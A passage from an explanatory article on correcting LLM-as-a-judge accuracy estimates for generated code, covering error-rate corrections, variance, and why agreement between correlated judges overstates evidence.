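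Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to language models and added an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. If m₀ wrong and m₁ correct solutions were used to measure the rates, and the new batch is very large, the variance of the estimate is approximately

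[(1 − p)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (1 − r − a)².

With 100 correct and 100 wrong solutions, the estimate in this example is 70%, plus or minus 14 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-reject rate, which is measured on correct solutions, so using 160 correct and 40 wrong solutions would reduce the margin to 12 points for the same amount of labelling. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

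The correction becomes unstable when the judge barely distinguishes correct code from wrong code, because the denominator is close to zero. With GPT-4-turbo's error rates on Python functions, the denominator would be 0.11, and a two-point error in the accepted share would move the estimate by 18 points.

The judge's error rates also have to apply to the new batch. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of correct code changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates may change, since judges often miss more of a stronger generator's mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates to compare two models can create a systematic bias. This happened when Li carried a judge's rates over from one agent version to the next.

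### Why agreement between judges isn't accuracy

Comparing one judge with another costs much less than labelling by hand, but it measures their agreement rather than their accuracy. *From Procedures to Permissions* reports 91% agreement between GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol on 100 records. GLM-5.2 had also generated the 4,413 records that it filtered, so comparing it with another company's model was a sensible precaution, but the paper reports no human labels.

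The inequality for sampled programs applies here too. Whenever two judges disagree, one of them is wrong, so with 9% disagreement their error rates add up to at least 9%. Agreement sets no upper limit on those error rates, because both judges can make the same mistakes. If both had accepted the same 20 faulty records and disagreed on nine others, they would still have agreed on 91 out of 100.

Adding more judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

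k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models classified pieces of text, and the correlation was 0.39, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* were worth 3.51, and varying the prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Neither study is about code, but a judge filter could easily have the same problem.

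Comparing judges is still an easy way to find pairs worth labelling, because when judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The builder also needs to label some pairs on which the judges agree, to find any mistakes they share. In the agent study, hand-labelling the same 100 records would have given rough estimates of both error rates for GLM-5.2 and for GPT-6 Sol.
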